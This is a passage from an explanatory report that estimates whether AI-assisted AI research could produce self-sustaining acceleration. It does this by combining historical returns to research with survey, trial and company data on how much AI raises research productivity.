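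In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues extended the proposal to randomise both labour and computing power, and suggested two cheaper alternatives. One is to replace human labour with AI labour in the experiment. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice both.

The survey would be cheap, but it is unlikely to reveal σ. With γ at one half, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish these cases. Multiplying labour by a hundred would raise research effort by factors of about 2, 10 and 30, which even a crude experiment could tell apart. A laboratory cannot hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it can run a hundred times as many AI agents, so the experiment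 looks more promising with AI labour. However, a hundred copies of one agent may all try the same ideas, and the result would then look like a shortage of computing power.

An experiment METR published in July 2026 shows the difficulty. According to Cunningham and colleagues, METR increased its spending on AI agents that were trying to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People, by contrast, achieved each further 1% speedup for about $2,500. The spending on agents covered both running them and the chips for their experiments, so it is hard to blame the plateau on a lack of experiments. The apple-picking model explains it better. To estimate σ, an experimenter would have to vary the two kinds of spending separately.

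## Estimate the returns to research from past data

Nobody has a good measurement of σ, but more evidence exists for r, the returns to research, because AI laboratories have been improving their software with growing staffs for over a decade. Economists estimate r by comparing how fast the software improved with how fast the research effort grew.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

In the research equation, long-run growth is λn/β, where n is the growth rate of research effort. Since r is λ/β, past growth rates reveal it:

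r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Growth rates here are in log points (natural logarithms per year), which can be added across inputs. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it grows by ln 3, or 1.10 log points. Staff at leading laboratories has grown by about 0.86 log points a year, or 2.4-fold, so r is 1.10 / 0.86 = 1.28. r also equals the doubling time of effort divided by the doubling time of efficiency, so if effort doubles every 13 months and efficiency every 9, r is 13/9, or about 1.4.

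The formula assumes a roughly balanced growth path, on which efficiency grows at a steady rate because rising effort just offsets rising difficulty. When growth is not steady, the research equation implies a correction:

r = (growth rate of efficiency + change in that rate / β) / growth rate of research effort

The change is proportional, so a growth rate that falls from 1.10 to 0.99 in a year has changed by −0.10. With β at 1, this slowdown lowers r from 1.28 to 1.16. With β at 0.3, it lowers r to 0.89, which is below the threshold. If the growth rate instead rose by 10% a year, r would be 1.66 with β at 0.3. Nobody could detect a 10% change in the growth rate of AI efficiency with current data.

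Cunningham and colleagues think steady growth is a reasonable benchmark for the past because algorithmic progress has been smooth. They don't expect that benchmark to hold if AI pushes research off its old path, which is when people will most want to know r.

### A chess engine with good records

The correction mattered a great deal for Stockfish, an open-source chess program and the one piece of software with detailed data. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied the program from 2013 to 2024. They measured its efficiency by converting gains in Elo rating, the standard scale of chess strength, into the speedup that would have produced the same gain, with about 99 points equal to one doubling of speed. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the platform where developers try out changes to the program.

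Dividing the 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in testing gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues instead fitted the full equation to 255 measurements of efficiency and got a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

The two answers differ because Stockfish was far from a balanced path. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19% a year. Efficiency was growing by 55% a year, and the fitted equation implies that this growth rate should have been falling by about 17% a year. Because β is low, the slowdown takes a long time, and eleven years of data were too few for the simple formula to work.

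This estimate is dated, concerns a chess program, and measures effort by counting experiments, not people. The fit is better than chance (p = 0.004), but Erdil and colleagues warn that cause and effect may run both ways, because developers may test more when they have promising ideas. Even so, the estimate is a reason to be cautious about every estimate that relies on division alone.

### Why Eth and Davidson put r above one

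Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more optimistic estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how fast software improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers grew, and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown.

They drew heavily on Epoch AI's earlier estimates. Erdil and colleagues had covered four fields besides chess, using published doubling times for efficiency and counts of the people who published papers in each field. The figures below for growth in authors are calculated from their simple ratios.

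| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Growth in authors, log points a year | Simple ratio | Fitted r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 0.08 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 0.07 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

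SAT solvers, which check whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once, have the highest r, partly because so few people joined the field. Their two-year doubling time is also a very rough estimate. Erdil and colleagues got it by combining the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in the field.

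The fitted values of r are less informative than they look. Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress in each field, which can't determine several unknowns, so they began with a range of plausible values for r, centred on 1 and stretching from 0.03 to 37. The figure for each field narrowed that range considerably, but results near 1 are still partly due to the range being centred there.

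A ratio estimated from past data also needs adjusting before it applies to a laboratory where AI does all the research. One adjustment raises the ratio, because the figures above mostly measure how much less computing is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Eth and Davidson also count new abilities and better performance as software progress. If better software makes each AI researcher more capable and also lets it run on less computing, measuring efficiency alone understates the return.

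Two other adjustments weaken the case for acceleration. In the past, laboratories got more chips for experiments every year, but a software-only acceleration would have to happen without that growth. Training each new generation of AI could also take months. Eth and Davidson accept that both would slow progress, but think more efficient algorithms could work around them. So the claim that r exceeds one depends on a judgement about bottlenecks as well as on the historical ratio.

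They also argue that soon after full automation, a laboratory could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. That would raise the initial pace of research, but it is not evidence about r.

### The published estimates

Tadepalli collects the main estimates of the returns to software research. The table below adds Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration.

| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Basis |
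|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Stockfish, equation fitted to data |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | none | 1–4 | doubling times in several fields, divided by growth in effort |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | progress in computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | progress in language models |
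| Tadepalli, 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | mainly the cost of running models |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | about 1 | none | training efficiency and total inputs, both tripling yearly |

(Davidson and Houlden wrote Forethought's simulation paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*)

Five of the six central estimates are at or above one, but they support self-sustaining acceleration less strongly than six independent measurements would. Forethought acknowledges that both of its papers rely heavily on the same earlier Epoch AI estimates. Two rows of the table concern computer vision, and Tadepalli also uses a computer-vision figure as one of four sources, so a mistake in how researchers measured progress in image recognition would affect much of the table.

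The ranges also don't all mean the same thing. The chess range comes from a standard error and reflects only statistical noise, while Davidson and Houlden's runs from a third of their central estimate to three times it. Every published range includes values on both sides of the threshold, except for Ho and Whitfill's language-model figure and Eth and Davidson's range, which starts at one.

### What counts as research effort

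The result of 1.28 from tripling efficiency and 0.86 log points of staff growth gives people all the credit. Laboratories also bought far more chips to run experiments, and research effort should include them. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending:

growth of research effort = sum of (spending share × growth rate) over all inputs

Spending shares are reasonable weights if laboratories spend sensibly. If another million dollars did more for research when spent on chips than on salaries, a laboratory would buy more chips until an extra million was equally useful on either. At that point, each input's share of spending equals the percentage rise in research effort from using 1% more of that input.

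Computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, or 1.19 log points. If computing gets half the weight, research effort grows by 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 1.19 = 1.03, and r falls from 1.28 to 1.07. The top of Tadepalli's range for the growth of effort is 1.15, which gives computing two thirds of the weight. At that rate, the same tripling of efficiency gives an r of 0.96.

Including computing power as a research input also lowers the loop strength under full automation, because AI labour then supplies only part of research effort. If experiments have half the weight, σ is one and computing power is fixed, the loop strength is 1.07 × 0.5, or about 0.53. It would be higher if better algorithms also made experiments need less computing power.

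The definition of staff matters even more. Headcount at leading laboratories has more than doubled each year since late 2022, but Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grows by only about 23% a year. Dividing the same tripling of efficiency by that figure gives an r of 5.3. Erdil and colleagues explain that such gaps are common in new fields because a narrow group starts small and can grow much faster than the wider community whose ideas it uses. If progress at leading laboratories depends largely on published research, the broader count deserves some weight. Headcount can also overstate growth in research effort, since it rises when a company hires salespeople.

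A laboratory could measure its research effort by its research budget, corrected for prices, instead of by headcount. Suppose the budget triples in a year, with half spent on computing, which gets 25% cheaper, and half on salaries, which rise by 10%. Average input prices then fall by about 0.10 log points, so real research effort grows by 1.10 + 0.10 = 1.20 log points. If efficiency also tripled, r is 0.92, whereas ignoring prices would give exactly 1. Cunningham and colleagues note that no ready-made price index suits AI research, so a laboratory would have to build its own.

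Division also produces a plausible r when the chosen input had no effect. Erdil and colleagues found this problem in Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy. Research effort and productivity had both risen so steadily since 1948 that 67 years of data provided only about as much information as three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.25, close to Bloom and colleagues' 0.32, but could not rule out a λ of zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that additional researchers had no effect.

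That means belief in the estimate has to come partly from outside the data, not that research is useless. In AI, staff, chips and training data have all grown quickly together, so it is just as hard to tell which of them caused the progress.

### How fast algorithms are improving

The numerator is less reliable than the denominator. Researchers rarely observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They usually estimate how much of AI's improvement came from more training computing and attribute the rest to algorithms, so any error about computing also distorts the estimate for algorithms. If outsiders believe that a laboratory's training computing grew 4-fold in a year when it really grew 8-fold, they will report a 3-fold gain from algorithms when the true gain was 1.5-fold. Cunningham and colleagues say that estimates of training computing have been uncertain since 2024, so the problem is worst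 for the newest models.

The next table applies two measures of research effort to estimates that Tadepalli and Cunningham et al. gather from the literature. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of general text.

| Measure of progress | Gain per year | r, staff only | r, half staff and half computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, gains that are the same at every scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 | 0.09 |
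| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Pretraining, 231 language models up to 2023 | about 3-fold | 1.28 | 1.07 |
| Cost of running open models, hardware gains removed | 3.2-fold | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.46 | 1.22 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.68 | 2.24 |

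The estimates in these rows differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest figure leaves out scale-dependent improvements, which make up most of the measured progress. The two highest include everything done after pretraining, such as training a model to reason through problems. Even within one method the uncertainty is large, with the 95% interval around the 3.5-fold estimate running from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

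Counting all stages seems right in principle, because a laboratory can use any kind of improvement to build better AI researchers. But the 10-fold figure is hard to combine with a staff growth rate from earlier years. If post-training only recently became productive, its first gains may be unusually easy to find.

#### Training and running costs

On fixed hardware, the compute needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers a laboratory has, while the compute needed for training affects how good the next model can be. An improvement can reduce one of these requirements without reducing the other.

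The price of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Putting 900-fold into the formula would give an r of about 8. But as Tadepalli explains, prices also fall because chips get cheaper, companies change what they charge, and laboratories spend more on training to save on running costs.

The last of these is easy to mistake for better algorithms. A laboratory can make a small model that is cheap to run by training it for much longer than usual or training it to imitate a large one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computing for training cuts running costs by about a factor of ten. This gain comes from using more computing, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips cannot keep repeating it.

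The 3.2-fold figure is meant to isolate the effect of algorithms. It is based on openly available models and excludes hardware improvements of about 1.3-fold a year. It is the most relevant row for the number of AI researchers, but the sample is small and covers only about a year and a half, and the 90% interval is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. With staff growth of 0.86, that interval alone gives values of r from 0.5 to 2.2.

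#### Better algorithms and better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress comes from better filtering of pretraining text and heavy spending on specialised data for later training stages.

Whether such gains belong in the numerator depends on how the laboratory got the data. If its researchers invent a better filter, the gain is a result of research and belongs there. If it pays outside experts to write thousands of worked solutions, it has bought an input, and that spending belongs in research effort. Suppose half of a year's 1.10 log points of progress came from bought data. If the supply of that data stopped growing, annual progress would fall to 0.55 log points, and r would fall from 1.28 to 0.64.

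To Cunningham and colleagues, filtering pretraining data looks like a one-time boost, but gains from data for the later stages of training could last longer because AI systems might help produce it. There are hardly any public figures on what laboratories spend on data, so nobody can yet make this correction properly.

### When past growth rates mislead

Many estimates divide progress in one period by effort in another. Tadepalli acknowledges doing this: his staff growth is mostly from late 2022 onwards, his figures for running costs cover April 2024 to November 2025, and some of his training estimates go back to 2012. Computer vision shows how much it can matter. Efficiency there grew by 0.92 log points a year from 2012 to 2022. Divided by the growth in authors over the same decade, that gives an r of 1.45, but divided by the recent growth in laboratory staff it gives 1.07. (The two measures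 also count different people, so the period isn't the only thing that changes.)

Even an accurate estimate of r from past data may not hold under full automation. Researchers can find each improvement only once, and Tadepalli points to some easy ones that have already been made, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Other improvements have a ceiling. If software already uses a chip at half its possible speed, better use of the chip can at most double the software's speed. On the other hand, AI researchers may be good at kinds of search that people never had the patience for. The historical r describes human researchers with a growing supply of chips, and there is no data yet on fully automated research.

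The newest problem is that headcounts leave out AI labour. OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months, so this missing input is growing rapidly in at least one laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues leave AI labour out of their calibration because they don't know its share of spending and because their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024, when AI labour was probably small.

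How much this matters depends on AI coding's share of research spending, which is unknown. A share that rises 100-fold cannot have started above 1%. If AI coding went from 0.2% to 20% of research spending over the six months, weighting its growth by its share at each moment adds about 0.2 log points to research effort, or 0.4 at an annual rate. Effort would then grow by 1.43 log points a year instead of 1.03, and a tripling of efficiency would imply an r of 0.77 instead of 1.07. If AI coding ended at 2% of spending, r would be about 1.03.

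Leaving out AI labour makes the estimate of r too high. But adding it to the latest year's figures can make the estimate too low, because efficiency takes time to respond to a sudden jump in effort, and the balanced-path assumption does not allow for that delay. Using only data from before coding agents became important avoids both problems, but the estimate must then be applied to a kind of research that had barely begun when the data end.

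## Measure what better AI adds to research and compare it with the threshold

The loop depends on both the returns to research, r, and how much research effort rises when AI gets better. Researchers have to measure the second as long as people, AI systems and experiments share the work.

Cunningham and colleagues break this half into two steps, which turns the formula for loop strength into

loop strength = r × (% rise in research effort from 1% more AI capability) × (% rise in AI capability from 1% more efficiency)

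They consider the middle factor the hardest of the three to measure. Laboratories and researchers have published many figures on how much AI helps with research, but most of those figures measure something else.

### From a faster task to a stronger loop

Suppose a laboratory gets an AI system that scores 10 points higher than its predecessor on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. A coding task that used to take ten hours now takes one.

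Researchers used to spend half their time on such tasks, and the rest of their work takes as long as before. They now finish a week's work in 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 weeks, so they are 1.8 times as productive.

The laboratory has no more chips for experiments than before. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If labour has a weight of one third and σ is one, research effort rises by a factor of 1.8^(1/3), or about 1.2. Over 10 ECI points, this is about 2% per point.

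| Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|
| Speed on one task | 10-fold |
| Productivity of a researcher | 1.8-fold |
| Total research effort | 1.2-fold |
| Rise in research effort per ECI point | 2% |

Only the last figure belongs in the loop condition. Someone who used the tenfold speed-up instead would get 23% per point, more than eleven times too much. (Percentages per point here are in log points, so they add up across points.)

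### What technical workers report

METR (2026) ran the most detailed survey, questioning 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful the work was to the person, the team or its leadership).

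The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR also asked about the gain in value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need to hire as a replacement. The medians ranged from 1.4-fold to 2-fold. METR expected the gain in value to be smaller because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the time saved is worth very little if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

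On one of the value questions, the median answer was 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5-fold. The median rose by 54% in the first year, but the forecast implies a rise of only 25% in the second.

These answers may well be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know its earlier research on exaggerated self-reports, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

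Randomised trials don't rely on self-reports, but they have other problems. In an early-2025 trial, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower, though the developers believed the tools had made them faster. A follow-up covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to Dubach, AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown.

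Between 30% and 50% of the developers in the follow-up also said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial understated its effect. As AI gets more useful, it becomes harder to find people who will work without it. METR (2026) is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to reduce this problem.

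The often-quoted 4-fold figure comes from Anthropic, which polled 130 employees on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It published the result in the model's system card, the document released with it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The estimate therefore excludes extra work such as unnecessary dashboards.

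Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, also warned that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. The poll does not necessarily contradict METR's lower figures, because Anthropic's staff had early access to a new model and METR found that people who use AI more report larger gains. But the poll measures workers' productivity, and the calculation requires total research effort.

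### What Anthropic's records measure

Company records don't depend on memory, but they often count output regardless of its importance. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic lists it among work that would not have happened without AI. The extra code has also made human review a bottleneck.

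Anthropic reports even larger gains on a single task. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. These figures don't measure how much faster Anthropic does research, and they depend on how inefficient the original code was.

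Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which sorts the company's research and development work by how much of it AI does. AI "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. For more than 90% of the work, AI either led or did large parts of the task under close human direction. None of the work was fully autonomous.

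The change over six months was rapid, but a share of tasks doesn't measure productivity. Under the ceiling formula for partial automation, the maximum gain depends heavily on which share is used. With σ at 0.5, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort at most 1.8-fold if it did 26% of the tasks, and at most 100-fold if it did 90%. People still supervise or direct all of this work, so neither share measures how many tasks AI can take over completely.

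The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic had Claude models propose a next step at 129 moments where one of its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's proposal above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This sample favoured the models because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher could have done better. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time.

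In a test published in April 2026, Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a whole research project on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This one project shows that agents can search well for a good answer when there is a clear score, but it doesn't show that they can choose which problems are worth solving.

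The psychologist Gary Marcus objects more broadly, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control. Anthropic had already argued that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, automating the rest of the work would bring compounding acceleration. But if the share of work that needs human taste stays fixed, automating the rest brings only a one-off gain, however large.

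### The calculation

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into a rough test of whether AI's contribution was large enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1 | efficiency and research effort both tripling each year |
| Rise in capability from 1% more efficiency | 6.5% | ECI scores of models trained with different amounts of computing power |
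| Gain in AI capability | 16 ECI points | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Gain in research effort | 4-fold | Anthropic's staff poll |

The 6.5 comes from Epoch's data, which imply that doubling the computing power used to train a model raises its score by about 4.5 ECI points. Multiplying computing power by e (about 2.72) therefore raises the score by about 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues define capability C as e^ECI, so one extra point multiplies C by e, and a 1% rise in computing power raises C by about 6.5%. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so 6.5 is also the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency.

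(The choice of units doesn't affect the result. On a scale with points half as large, the same improvement would earn twice as many points, each adding half as much research effort.)

The loop reaches the threshold when the three factors multiply to one, so research effort per ECI point has to rise by at least

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154, or about 15%

To see why, suppose efficiency doubles and AI gains 4.5 points. At 15.4% each, those points raise the log of research effort by 0.69, so effort doubles. Since r is 1, this eventually doubles efficiency again. If each point added less than 15.4%, efficiency would less than double the second time.

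Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

For the observed value, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI had not yet made engineers more productive in February 2025. If research effort then rose 4-fold over 16 points, the average gain was

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

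The loop strength is therefore 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. The loop would have reached the threshold if the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 had raised research effort about 12-fold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

If the loop strength s stayed at 0.56, the loop would multiply long-run growth by about 2.3, according to the formula 1/(1−s), as long as computing power and other outside inputs kept growing.

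### Changing the inputs

Whether the observed gain exceeds the threshold depends heavily on r. Ho and Whitfill estimated r at 1.89 for language models, which lowers the threshold to 1 / (1.89 × 6.5), or about 8% per point, just below the observed 9%. At that threshold, Anthropic's staff would have needed only a 3.7-fold gain over the 16 points, slightly less than they reported.

The gain in research effort is just as uncertain, but the error is probably in the other direction. Anthropic's staff estimated their own output, not that of the whole laboratory, which is also limited by its supply of chips. If labour has a weight of one third, making it 4 times as productive raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which is only 3% per ECI point.

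The table shows the loop strength for different combinations, all using 16 points. The 1.4-fold and 2-fold gains are the ends of the range from METR's survey, though most respondents worked outside the leading laboratories.

| Gain from AI over 16 points | Research effort per point | r = 0.83 | r = 1 | r = 1.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 4-fold, labour with one-third weight | 3% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
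| 2-fold | 4% | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.06 |

Only one of the twelve cases exceeds the threshold, and it combines a high r with a productivity gain that Anthropic itself considers too high. So the evidence suggests the loop strength was below one over this period, but does not show whether it was nearer 0.1 or 0.6.

Researchers can also easily combine an estimate of r with a measured gain that defines research effort differently. If r is high because the estimate counts only staff, applying it to a gain in total research effort overstates the loop's strength. The r of 1 used here counts computing power as an input, so it makes sense to give labour only its share.

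The other inputs matter less. The 4-fold gain is for Mythos Preview and the 16-point improvement is for Opus 4.8, but with r at 1, a 4-fold gain would meet the condition only if AI had improved by nine points or fewer. If AI had already made workers 1.3 times as productive in March 2025, as METR's respondents recalled, the remaining gain is 3.1-fold and the average gain per point falls from 9% to 7%.

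The elasticity of 6.5 could be too high for a laboratory with fixed hardware. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest algorithmic gains helped large training runs most, so better algorithms may not fully replace a larger run. If the elasticity were 4, each ECI point would have to add 25% to research effort.

#### Estimating the same quantity from spending

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the middle factor without asking anyone about productivity. They multiply the number of AI researchers by a measure of their quality, C^γ, to get the amount of effective AI labour. The exponent γ measures how much better AI is worth compared with more copies of the same AI. They then use the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers as the weight:

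rise in research effort per ECI point = γ × share of research spending on running AI

A 2023 study of the trade-off between training and running AI implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. An extra ECI point is therefore worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies. If γ is 0.3, AI running costs would have to be 0.154/0.3, or 51%, of all research spending to reach the threshold. If γ is 0.15, the threshold would not be reached even if all research spending went to running AI.

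No laboratory has published this share. The part of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have been 1% or less at the start, and its average since early 2025 was probably far below half. The method also gives reason to doubt the 4-fold gain, because 9% per point would require AI running costs to average at least 29% of research spending.

The result from spending is not decisive, though. The values of γ predate coding agents. A fixed γ also implies that enough copies of a weak model can do whatever a strong one can, which Tadepalli rejects. If a better model can do research tasks that no number of weaker ones could, the formula understates what the better model adds.

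### Signs that the value is rising

The average gain per point over 16 points can be much lower than the current gain. Suppose the first eight points raised research effort by only 10%, because early coding agents needed constant correction, and the next eight raised it 3.6-fold. The total gain would still be 4-fold and the average 9% per point. But the first eight points would have added about 1% each and the next eight 16% each, which is above the threshold.

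Cunningham and colleagues expect such a rise. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a later note, two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

If AI's contribution is growing quickly, AI progress might already be speeding up. In May 2026, Todd thought it was too early to tell (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Mythos Preview seemed to be ahead of the trend, but it was a single model, and an unusually large increase in training compute could have produced the jump.

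In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself, but estimated that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, near the bottom of the range in the table. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, one of Naam's main arguments was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. On this view, AI had raised the level of research productivity without raising the rate of progress.

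In the research equation, progress can hold steady even when AI adds to research effort. If AI doubles research effort while the problems become twice as hard, progress continues at its old pace, but without AI it would have slowed. A steady rate therefore does not show that AI contributed nothing or that the loop is weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar result from a model of successive development cycles, in which a loop can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible. In the same model, higher baseline research productivity speeds up progress without affecting whether the loop is above the threshold.

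In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. By November, it was telling prospective investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

A few days after that disclosure, METR published a study based on extensive access to Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, quotes the study's main finding: in October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

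If training computing keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress has to more than double for capability to grow twice as fast. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, tripling algorithmic efficiency each year adds about 7 ECI points a year, and training computing, which has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, adds about 10. To raise the total from 17 points a year to 34, algorithms would have to contribute 24 points instead of 7. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have nearly tripled the pace of algorithmic progress.

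If λ is 1, a tripling of research effort over 16 ECI points would be a gain of about 7% per point. The true figure would be higher if most of the gain came in the last few points, or if faster progress had already brought Anthropic to harder problems. The conversion is rough because METR used Anthropic's internal capability index instead of the ECI, but it suggests that the 4-fold gain in the calibration might be less exaggerated than the surveys imply.

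The study weakens Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating, at least for one company and one kind of task. It is harder to judge by how much, because METR relied on data that outsiders cannot check and Anthropic redacted much of the public version. Critics cited in the Hyperdimensional post also noted that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. More chips for experiments could speed up algorithmic progress even if computing for training grew at its usual rate. The 80% is METR's guess at how much of the acceleration remains after accounting for such explanations.

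Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the loop had crossed the threshold, because a loop strength of 0.5 can double long-run growth when outside inputs keep growing. METR would have to know how much each further improvement in AI adds to research, not only the total added so far, to tell a strong but fading loop from a self-sustaining one.

### Why the result is compatible with Tadepalli's

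Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is not currently strong enough, but both of Tadepalli's conditions for self-sustaining acceleration held in 49% of his random draws. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much improvements in AI add to research now, while people still do much of it, whereas Tadepalli's conditions describe the limit the loop approaches as AI takes over more of the tasks.

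Suppose r is 1.07 and AI currently supplies a fifth of research effort. A 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by 0.2%, so the loop strength is about 0.2. If AI later supplies almost all research effort, the same r gives a loop strength close to 1.07. The loop has then gone from far below the threshold to slightly above it, even though the difficulty of research hasn't changed.

Whether the loop reaches the threshold depends on how fast the human-only share of tasks shrinks (the capability condition). It also depends on experiments, which Tadepalli leaves out. If experiments kept half the weight in research effort and better algorithms did not reduce the resources they need, the loop strength would stop rising at about 0.53.

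The calculations also cover different parts of the loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, better training algorithms produce more capable AI. Tadepalli's efficiency condition counts the additional AI researchers that a laboratory can run on the same chips. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add this second part to their model, so that more capable AI also finds ways to run AI more cheaply, which pays for more AI research. If running costs are a fifth of research spending, and λ and β are 1 for both kinds of algorithm, the total rises from 0.56 to 0.70. The calibration therefore probably omits a real part of the loop, though perhaps a small one so far.

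### Data that laboratories could publish

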